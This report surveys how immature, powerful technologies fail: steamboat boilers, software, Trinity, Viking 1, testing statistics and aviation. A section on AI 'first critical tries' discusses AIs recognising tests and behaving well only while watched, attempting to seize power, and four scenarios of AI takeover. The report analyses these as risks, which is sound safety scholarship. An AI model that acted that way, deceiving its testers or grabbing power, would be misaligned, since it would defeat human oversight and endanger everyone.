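# Limiting the mistakes made with powerful technologies that are still immature

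## New technologies, their failures and the harm that follows

A technology is immature when its builders and operators do not yet know well how it fails, and powerful when a single failure can harm many people or do lasting damage. High-pressure steam engines were both in the early nineteenth century, as were nuclear reactors in the middle of the twentieth, and the most capable AI systems are both today. Their builders make mistakes that no handbook could have covered.

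With a powerful technology, the size and spread of mistakes matter as much as their number. A new kettle with a bad handle burns a few hands before the maker fixes it. A fault in every boiler of a river fleet, or in a program that runs on millions of machines, can do great harm before anyone understands the first case, and some harm leaves nobody able to repair the damage and try again. Engineers and regulators limit such harm by testing technologies, releasing them in stages, restricting their speed, using distance and barriers, designing them to fail harmlessly, adding independent safeguards, reporting incidents and sometimes deciding to stop.

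Here, a mistake is a wrong belief or decision by the people who design, run or regulate a system. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its designers intended. An accident is a failure that causes serious harm. A near miss is a failure or unsafe event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An incident is any reportable unsafe event, from a near miss to an accident, though laws often define the word more narrowly.

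In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies safety, traces the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, to managers' decisions to save money by eliminating refrigeration, putting off maintenance and cutting the workforce. In this report's terms, those decisions were the mistakes, a similar leak the year before without catastrophic consequences was a near miss, and the 1984 leak was the accident. A system can also fail when none of its parts break. Leveson's examples are the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, in which each component met its specification but the design of the whole system was flawed.

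### Why young technologies fail more often

The most obvious reason new machines fail is that nobody has yet seen all the ways they can go wrong, and testers look mainly for the ones they can imagine. Commercial pressure gives them less time to look. According to Leveson, a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a product in the early twentieth century, and two or three years by 2004.

New technologies also tend to lack a theory of how they work. Inventors can make a machine work long before anyone can explain it, and until then they cannot calculate how close it runs to its limits. They have to learn by trial and error, which is slow.

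In an old trade, standards and design habits hold much of what people have learned from accidents. A new technology either has no standards or displaces the old ones. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software checks. The machine massively overdosed six people. Three decades later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power were still replacing hardware backups with software.

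Operators are new to the technology too. Schools do not yet teach it, employers cannot find experienced staff, and designers often assume more skill and care than users have. The design also keeps changing. Once a version works, customers want a more powerful one, which runs at pressures, speeds or scales that nobody has experience with.

### Reliability growth

Failure rates usually fall as engineers find the causes of failures and remove them. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described the pattern in the early 1960s after plotting the failure records of several kinds of machine. His model is

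cumulative failure rate = K × T^(−a)

Here T is the total number of operating hours so far, and the cumulative failure rate is the number of failures so far divided by T. The constant K sets the starting level for a given product. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how fast the product improves. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the formula gives a straight line that slopes downward.

Suppose a = 0.4 and a machine has failed 20 times in its first 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.02 per hour. Ten times the hours multiply the cumulative rate by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40, so after 10,000 hours it is about 0.008 per hour. The total number of failures has risen from 20 to about 80, because hours grew faster than the rate fell. Failures per year can therefore rise even as a technology becomes safer per hour, if its use grows fast enough.

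Duane's curve summarises experience and is not a law of nature. It holds while engineers trace each failure to its cause and correct it, and while the conditions of use stay roughly the same. It reveals little about rare, severe failures, which may not occur at all in the recorded hours of operation. Above all, the curve no longer holds when the design changes, because a new design brings new ways of failing. The failure rate can jump, and part of the earlier experience no longer applies. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) replace their leading models every few months, so experience with one model is only a partial guide to the next.

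### High-pressure steam on American rivers

In the late eighteenth century, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold steam engines that ran at low pressure, 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure could deliver more power for less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) presents this history as a warning to programmers, and the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

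The new engines were first widely used on steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion on an American boat came in June 1816, on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. The federal Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths in the same period.

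Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to the pumps that fed water to the boilers, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped when the boat stopped. The crew kept the fires burning to save time at departure, so the water level sank and the fire weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. Boatmen knew that explosions were associated with low water, but not why. One popular theory held that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen exploded.

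Engineers added safety valves to steam boilers, along with lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because the designers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and partly because operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the valve. Some operators had served apprenticeships of only three months. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) relates that in December 1850 the engineer of the *Knoxville* turned down a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business, and that the boat blew up at its New Orleans wharf the same day.

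Research began after the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people. The Secretary of the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, money for experiments that it estimated would cost about $1,500. Historians regard this as the first federal research grant. The Institute's team built a small glass boiler, in which they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They found that cold water injected into a hot boiler lowered the pressure, although a respected engineer had taught that it flashed into explosive steam. They also burst boilers by raising the pressure slowly, which disproved the boatmen's belief that only a sudden rise was dangerous. The melting plugs turned out to be unreliable because steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy.

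The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. More than 300 people were aboard by the best estimates, and 117 survived. The law Congress passed that year was weak. It required inspectors to be skilled and to have no stake in making engines or boilers, but it set no criteria for an inspection. Inspectors' only income from the post was the $5 the owner paid them for each visit. Many inspections were superficial and some were fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, in part because many owners had no money to pay damages.

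The law of 1852 went much further. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required licenses for engineers and pilots, a safety valve in a locked case, an adequate water supply and iron plates stamped with their quality. It also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat until it complied.

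Scholars disagree about how much credit the law deserves. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described a failed unregulated system that gave way to increasingly enlightened regulation. The economists Langlois and colleagues answer that the unregulated system was not failing. On the western rivers, explosions per person-mile had been falling since the 1820s. They attribute the decline to better workmanship, stronger boiler heads, glass water gauges and a separate pump that fed the boilers even at the dock. They also think the spread of research may have done more than the rules.

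Their own statistics still suggest that the second law reduced explosions. They find no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a clear drop after the 1852 law. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, but the actual figure was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022. The new pumps and gauges spread in the same years, so the calculation cannot show precisely how much of the drop was due to the law.

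As part of the programme, the Treasury had hundreds of boats fitted with the Evans safety guard, a warning device that relied on a melting alloy. According to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well, and the engineers, who saw it as a threat to their control of the machinery, forced it out of use by the early 1860s.

The law did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reported that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions. Britain enforced high standards earlier, and in 1905 it had 14 deaths from boiler explosions, compared with 383 in the United States. That year a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 workers. HSE Blog lists the disaster among those that prompted the American Society of Mechanical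 Engineers to publish its first boiler code in 1914, almost a century after the explosion on the *Washington*.

### What Leveson carries over to software

Leveson saw software engineering lagging behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind steam engines. Her first remedy was to keep designs simple and let complexity grow only as fast as experience. She contrasted two computerised systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian system had about 6,000 lines of simple code, which its builders could check with formal methods as well as tests. The British system, for the Sizewell B reactor, had 100,000 lines and combined control with shutdown, breaking the rule that the two should be independent.

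She also asked programmers to test their beliefs about safety by experiment, as the Franklin Institute had done. Engineers were using methods meant to make software safer, and some authorities were requiring them, before anyone had shown that the methods worked.

The public blamed boiler explosions on operators far more than on designers. Leveson found that people in her own day still tended to blame operators, although a screen or an alarm system had often made the operator's error likely. She wanted those who lead work on safety-critical software to be licensed, and she wanted standards to set criteria for an acceptable method rather than prescribe one.

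Leveson did not want to hold the technology back. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, and both achieved little more than delay. She preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who also thought high voltage dangerous but worked on devices to make it safe.

The comparison between boilers and software is more convincing for institutions than for technique. The main danger with a boiler is that it bursts, and an inspector can test for this with water and a pressure gauge, but there is no equivalent test for software. Leveson herself noted that computers also control systems so destructive that even a few accidents may be disastrous, which leaves less room to learn from accidents as the steamboat trade did.

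### Expected harm

The steamboat record contains three quantities that rise and fall separately, and a simple formula connects them:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

Exposure is the number of people subject to a technology in a given period, or the number of times or hours it is used. The averages below are calculated from Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for the western rivers, which count crew as well as passengers.

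| Period | Exposure (million person-miles a year) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per explosion | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 38 | 5 | 18 |
| 1846–50 | 1,435 | 8.9 | 11 | 144 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 2.3 | 12 | 72 |

Between the first two periods the explosion rate fell by three quarters, as the economists say. But traffic grew sixteenfold and the average explosion killed twice as many people, so deaths rose eightfold. The public alarm that Burke describes therefore had a real cause. After 1852 the explosion rate fell by three quarters again, and deaths halved even though traffic grew by 80%.

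Each way of limiting mistakes acts mainly on one of the three factors. Staged release expands a technology's use in steps, with a check before each one. Staged release and limits on speed keep exposure low while the failure rate is still high or unknown, and a decision to stop ends further exposure. Testing, incident reports and other lessons that engineers learn from use lower the failure rate.

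Containment reduces the harm per failure by using distance or barriers to keep the effects away from people and the environment. The Franklin Institute relied on it when it burst its boilers in a quarry. Fail-safe design also reduces the harm per failure, because the system fails into a harmless state even if nobody acts. Independent safeguards can stop a failure before it does damage. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia proposed something of this kind for steamboats. It said builders should copy the gunpowder makers, who gave their works one weak wall or roof to direct a blast away from people. The state legislature ignored the proposal.

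Expected harm is an average, so two technologies can have the same expected harm even if their accidents differ greatly in number and size. If one kills a single person in each of a thousand accidents and another kills a thousand people in one accident, the expected harm may be equal, but only the first gives its engineers a chance to correct the design between accidents.

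## When people can learn from a mistake and when they cannot

People have made most technologies safe by correcting them after they failed. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended this practice in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that under trial and error, people accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. He contrasted it with "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try a new thing until someone has shown that it is safe. The economist David Pearce had proposed such a rule, arguing that a technology should be kept out of use until its developers had solved the problems it would create.

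Wildavsky thought a rule of trial without error would defeat its own purpose. Taken literally, it would forbid all action, because nobody knows in advance how every action will turn out. It would also prolong existing dangers. Current technologies and diseases go on hurting people until somebody tries a replacement or a cure, and the rule would make such trials harder and therefore rarer. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had already argued in *Risk and Culture* that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where it may fall on people who have no experience of it.

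The history of American steamboats partly supports his view. Builders made the boats safer per mile well before there was an effective law, but boatmen could not explain the explosions from experience alone. People learn most from errors when the errors are small and somebody investigates them, which is why people in aviation collect reports of events that hurt nobody.

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes humanity's usual strategy as trial and error, in which people allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise. He lists asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change as hard cases, but says that for each there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects the strategy to keep working with AI in the short term but doubts it will over a longer period, because it works only if capabilities grow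 slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can completely misjudge a sudden jump. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Errors that leave nobody to learn

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). Harm is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if they die or suffer permanent, crippling damage. Endurable harms range in scope from the theft of one person's car to a national recession, and terminal ones from a fatal car crash to genocide. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently.

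Bostrom argued that human attitudes to danger come from long experience with wild animals, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents such as the one at Bhopal. These dangers recurred many times, and the survivors adjusted. People cannot learn to handle existential risks this way, so he concluded that they must foresee such a disaster rather than react to it. Similarly, a town destroyed by an accident cannot learn from it, though other towns can.

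Wildavsky distrusted this line of argument, objecting that the smallest probability of an irreversible disaster could then outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom's premise does not require that, because the probability of the disaster still matters. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price states the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation to give a sense of scale, with about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year. He would treat the resulting rate, roughly one accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species.

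### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose that one failure would be irrecoverable. Let p₁ be the chance of it in the first trial, p₂ the chance in the second if the first went well, and so on. People come through only if every trial succeeds, so

chance of ruin over n trials = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each trial has a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, over 50 trials and about 63% over 100. If the chance instead starts at 10% but halves after each trial because people learn, the chance of at least one mistake levels off at about 19%, even though the first trial is ten times as dangerous.

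| Chance of ruin in each trial | Total after 5 trials | Total after 50 trials | Total if the trials never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 5% | 39% | 100% |
| 10%, halving each time | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 10%, falling by a tenth each time | 35% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% divided by the trial's number (10%, 5%, 3.3% …) | 21% | 37% | 100% |

The total chance of ruin depends on how fast people learn. If the chance in each trial is only a tenth lower than in the one before, ruin is more likely than not, even though every trial is safer than the last. In the last row, people also keep improving forever, but by less each time, and the total chance approaches 100%. It levels off below 100% only if the chances for the individual trials add up to a finite sum, however many trials there are.

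People cannot learn from a failure that they don't recover from, so the chance of such a failure can fall only through what they learn from failures they survive, from research, or from the passage of time, though waiting has its own drawbacks. In the case where the chance halves with each trial, 10 of the 19 percentage points of total risk come from the first trial, before anyone has learned from it. To reduce that part of the risk, people have to learn beforehand from weaker versions of the technology or from calculation.

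### Trinity: calculation in place of trial

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to rely on calculation to judge whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had worried that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Bostrom calls the bomb's first detonation, the Trinity test of July 1945, the first existential risk that humans created. He counts it as a risk even though the disaster was physically impossible, because he argues that people must act on what they know at the time.

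In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work settled the question. Enrico Fermi, who did not believe in the danger either, offered bets on it at the test to relieve the tension. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report of August 1946, so their reasoning before the test may have differed in detail.

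A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons cause the main loss by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. Where they had no measurements, they chose the assumption that made the danger greatest. For example, they did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

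Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the one feature the physicists called disquieting was that the ratio of losses to gains fell to only about 1.6 as the temperature rose. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat air that much, and even then another process would drain energy from the electrons and stop the reaction. The physicists still asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

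Bethe made a separate argument that did not depend on their figures. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb stays far cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions around the bomb must therefore be rarer than in stars, which burn slowly and had in effect already provided a more severe test.

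Other bomb calculations went wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure. The designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the yield, so even perfect arithmetic would have given the wrong answer.

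Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such errors matter most when the calculated risk is tiny. An expert who calculates a probability is giving the probability on condition that the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain a flaw, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

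Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A second argument based on different premises, such as Bethe's comparison with the stars, would help, but more decimal places in the calculation would not. Ord and colleagues use the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

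The Trinity physicists could replace a trial with a calculation because they had a theory of nuclear reactions and could assume the most dangerous plausible value for every unknown. Steamboat builders in the 1820s had no comparable theory of boilers, and AI developers have no theory that lets them calculate how a more capable model will behave.

### Viking 1: losing the means of repair

Spacecraft engineers have excellent theory, but nobody can reach a spacecraft after launch. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) uses two NASA losses to show how much that matters. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods.

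The Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had prepared for problems like this by letting the lander accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers on Earth sent an update that was supposed to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive commands. If the computer had been in a laboratory, a programmer could have restored the old code in minutes. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

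Most software errors on the Viking lander could be fixed over its radio link, but an error that broke the link could not, even if it came in a routine update. Before changing a system, its operators therefore need to consider whether a failure could disable the means of repair, as well as how large the change is. Yudkowsky compares the link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold up its weight but do not remove it. The lander was still physically out of reach, so no one could repair it once the link failed.

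His other example, Mars Observer, concerns what engineers can learn before launch. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had test chambers, experience from earlier probes and near-complete knowledge of the physics, but no chamber on Earth could reproduce 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

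### The dispute over "first critical tries" with AI

In the debate about AI, a critical try is an occasion when an AI system could kill or disempower humanity if it tried, so humanity could not recover from a mistake about the system's goals. Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at superintelligence. His critics reply that developers build many AI systems and learn from each of them. He answers that a project can allow only one attempt even if its parts allow several, and that inferring otherwise is a fallacy of composition.

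He illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929. French soldiers could lose many fights without losing the country, and their generals had the lessons of the First World War. But Germany attacked through the forested Ardennes, which the French command expected to delay an army for at least three days and probably a week. France fell before it could use what it had learned. Similarly, a new shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it doesn't get another chance if it runs out of money.

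Yudkowsky says his claim is that people learn too little from earlier AI systems, not that they learn nothing. People can be sure of surviving an experiment only if the AI involved cannot kill everyone, so a theory of safety tested on such systems must also hold for one that can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would be honest with a billion. Even a dishonest person has good reason to repay the ten dollars. Unlike a rocket, a capable AI may be able to recognize a test, and may behave well only while it believes that people are testing it.

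The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that anyone who never wants a certain failure must avoid it every time, including the first. In this sense, even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would learn nothing from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. A failure that would be final is a reason for alarm only if there is also some reason to think it reasonably likely.

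Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where the stakes are lower. He thinks much of the worry about AI depends on whether such practice is possible, which is a separate question from whether a critical try exists. Developers might, for instance, catch an AI in a failed attempt to seize power and learn from the attempt.

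He also asks whether critical tries have to occur at all, and separates four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity:

- A single AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it if they coordinated.
- Several AIs could do it without coordinating, if all of them sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen over a long period, if people failed to correct each case in time.

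Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single AI from having enough power to take over on its own, by spreading power widely and improving defences. Ruling out a coordinated takeover is harder, because people will probably need some powerful AIs to restrain others. The longer people can keep AIs from being able to take over, the more time they have to notice and fix problems.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment (making an AI's goals safe for people) right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing beforehand. He argues that they can build small models of alignment failures and work towards standards, which they cannot yet meet, for understanding a model's internal workings. He also expects them to train systems continuously as capability rises, with no single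 great leap from weak to strong. His main worry is institutional. When a bridge falls down, its builders have to solve the problem, but companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try plays down what people learn from non-critical tries. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 post, he restated his position that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. In his account, the process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AIs that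 can manage the problem from then on.

Marks's description has the same form as the ruin formula, with a separate chance of ruin at each level and learning between levels. Yudkowsky in effect expects a high chance of ruin at the decisive level whatever happened before it, while Marks expects earlier work to reduce that chance. Neither offers a measurement that would show who is right. Another commenter suggests that with one critical try and ordinary human optimism, the odds of success might be about two in three, but expects more than one such try. With two independent tries, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%.

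The same commenter treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree that people can change. A try is less of a first if people have already run realistic tests that the AI could not recognise as tests. Monitoring and redundant safeguards make the try less critical because they let people survive a failure.

According to a former aerospace engineer who joined the discussion, roughly half of all CubeSats, very small satellites that students often build, never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days until about 2009. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%, mainly because some companies launched many copies of one design and newcomers could buy parts that had already flown. This familiarity helped because the later satellites closely resembled the earlier ones. Superintelligent AI may not resemble today's models that closely, and unlike a satellite, it would be able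 to work against its testers.

### Could safety measures make the failure worse?

If small failures teach and large ones may be final, preventing small failures could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, build an argument of this kind around a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall. It will only let her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so a friend should refuse. The three philosophers argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

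1. A safety failure is certain to occur. They suggest counting as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising scalpels does not make them more dangerous over time, and maintenance checklists do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous. Even if checklists contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, the philosophers say, the benefits of air travel would still clearly outweigh the harm.

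Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precise control while destruction does not. Even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a brief lapse with a very powerful system could be disastrous.

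Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the harm. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI has spread. But they doubt that such measures can keep up as the potential harm grows, and they warn that mitigation may itself delay a failure until AI is more powerful.

Holists consider more than the first failure. Some hope that a serious first failure would teach more than a mild one, some think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, and some want to prevent smaller disasters on the way to a catastrophe that nobody can avert. The philosophers reply to the first group that the argument against chalk applies again to every later climb, but they admit they have no decisive answer to the suggestion that one bad fall might end all climbing.

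A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the premises. Suppose AI passes through five levels of power, and a failure does 1 unit of harm at the lowest level, 10 at the next, and so on up to 10,000.

| Chance of failure at each level | Expected harm if development ends at the first failure | Expected harm if development continues after failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 391 | 5,556 |
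| 10% | 738 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 107 | 111 |

If the first failure ends development, cutting the chance of failure at each level from 50% to 10% nearly doubles the expected harm, because more failures happen at the highest levels. So the philosophers' worry can be justified even when failure is not certain. But cutting the chance to 1% reduces the expected harm far below what it was at 50%, because development probably reaches the fifth level without any failure. The philosophers' first premise excludes this outcome, because it assumes that development has no final level and continues until a failure occurs.

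If development continues after failures, every improvement in safety reduces the expected harm. The argument therefore holds only if early failures stop or redirect the technology, or if people at least learn enough from them to make later levels safer. The history of steamboats gives little support for this, since hundreds of explosions did not stop the trade.

Safety measures can still speed up a dangerous technology, as chalk speeds up a climber. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI industry that looks safe will attract more money and may advance faster. Nielsen similarly thinks that much alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities and does nothing to make the world less vulnerable to the technologies that AI may help people invent. Whether a given measure has this effect is an empirical question that can't be settled by the climbing analogy.

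The philosophers describe a measure that their argument doesn't apply to. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow a fall. The philosophers accept that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because her expected injury may be smaller even though she climbs higher.

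## Testing and staged release

The most direct way to learn how a new technology fails is to try it where failure does little harm, then let more people use it if nothing goes wrong. Both steps depend on how strongly a run without failures shows that the technology is safe. Engineers can calculate this exactly under simple assumptions, and for powerful technologies the evidence is usually too weak.

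### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a machine has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By a common convention, testers rule out a value of p if a machine that bad would have had less than a 5% chance of passing their test. The highest value they cannot rule out then satisfies

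(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 uses without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 100 uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for hours or miles as well as uses, as long as the failure rate stays constant.

American and European aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this limit, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems. To demonstrate this rate by testing, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which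 is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. RAND found that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, as reported in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021). Developers would want to change the software long before then.

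Engineers learn more from tests that produce failures, because they can remove the causes, but further testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that had failed 40 times after 6,380 units of running time in testing. They estimated that it would then run for 289 units on average before failing again. At the 130th failure, after 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Gains shrink because testing tends to reveal the common faults early and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

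Engineers try to reach very high reliability by combining tests with calculation. If an aircraft can fly on either of two engines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance of both failing on the same flight is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. Engineers then only have to test each engine to the 1 in 10,000 standard.

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, doubts in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that such calculations can support claims of one failure in a billion hours. He argues that nobody can be sure how closely a test resembles real use. Testers check whether an engine can survive bird strikes by firing birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still dispute how many to fire, of what kind and at what speed. Real birds also fly in flocks,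 so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Engineers can tolerate such small doubts in most of their work, but not when they claim near-certainty.

### How airliners became reliable

Airliners have become extremely reliable. Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, mentions that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one per million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Airlines have flown many later designs long enough to check regulators' predictions against the service records, which usually confirm them. Downer's *Rational Accidents* presents airliners as the only technology that has demonstrably reached a level of reliability that tests and models should be unable to secure.

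His explanation is that regulators do not really rely on the tests and models. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new type will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change so little. They waited until air forces had used fly-by-wire controls (which send the pilot's commands electronically) and new composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, although both promised large fuel savings.

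The industry also investigates its crashes thoroughly, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find a cause. Two de Havilland Comets, which were early jet airliners, broke up in 1953 and 1954. Investigators found that stress had built up at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are often specific to one design, so they stay useful only if the next aircraft closely resembles the last.

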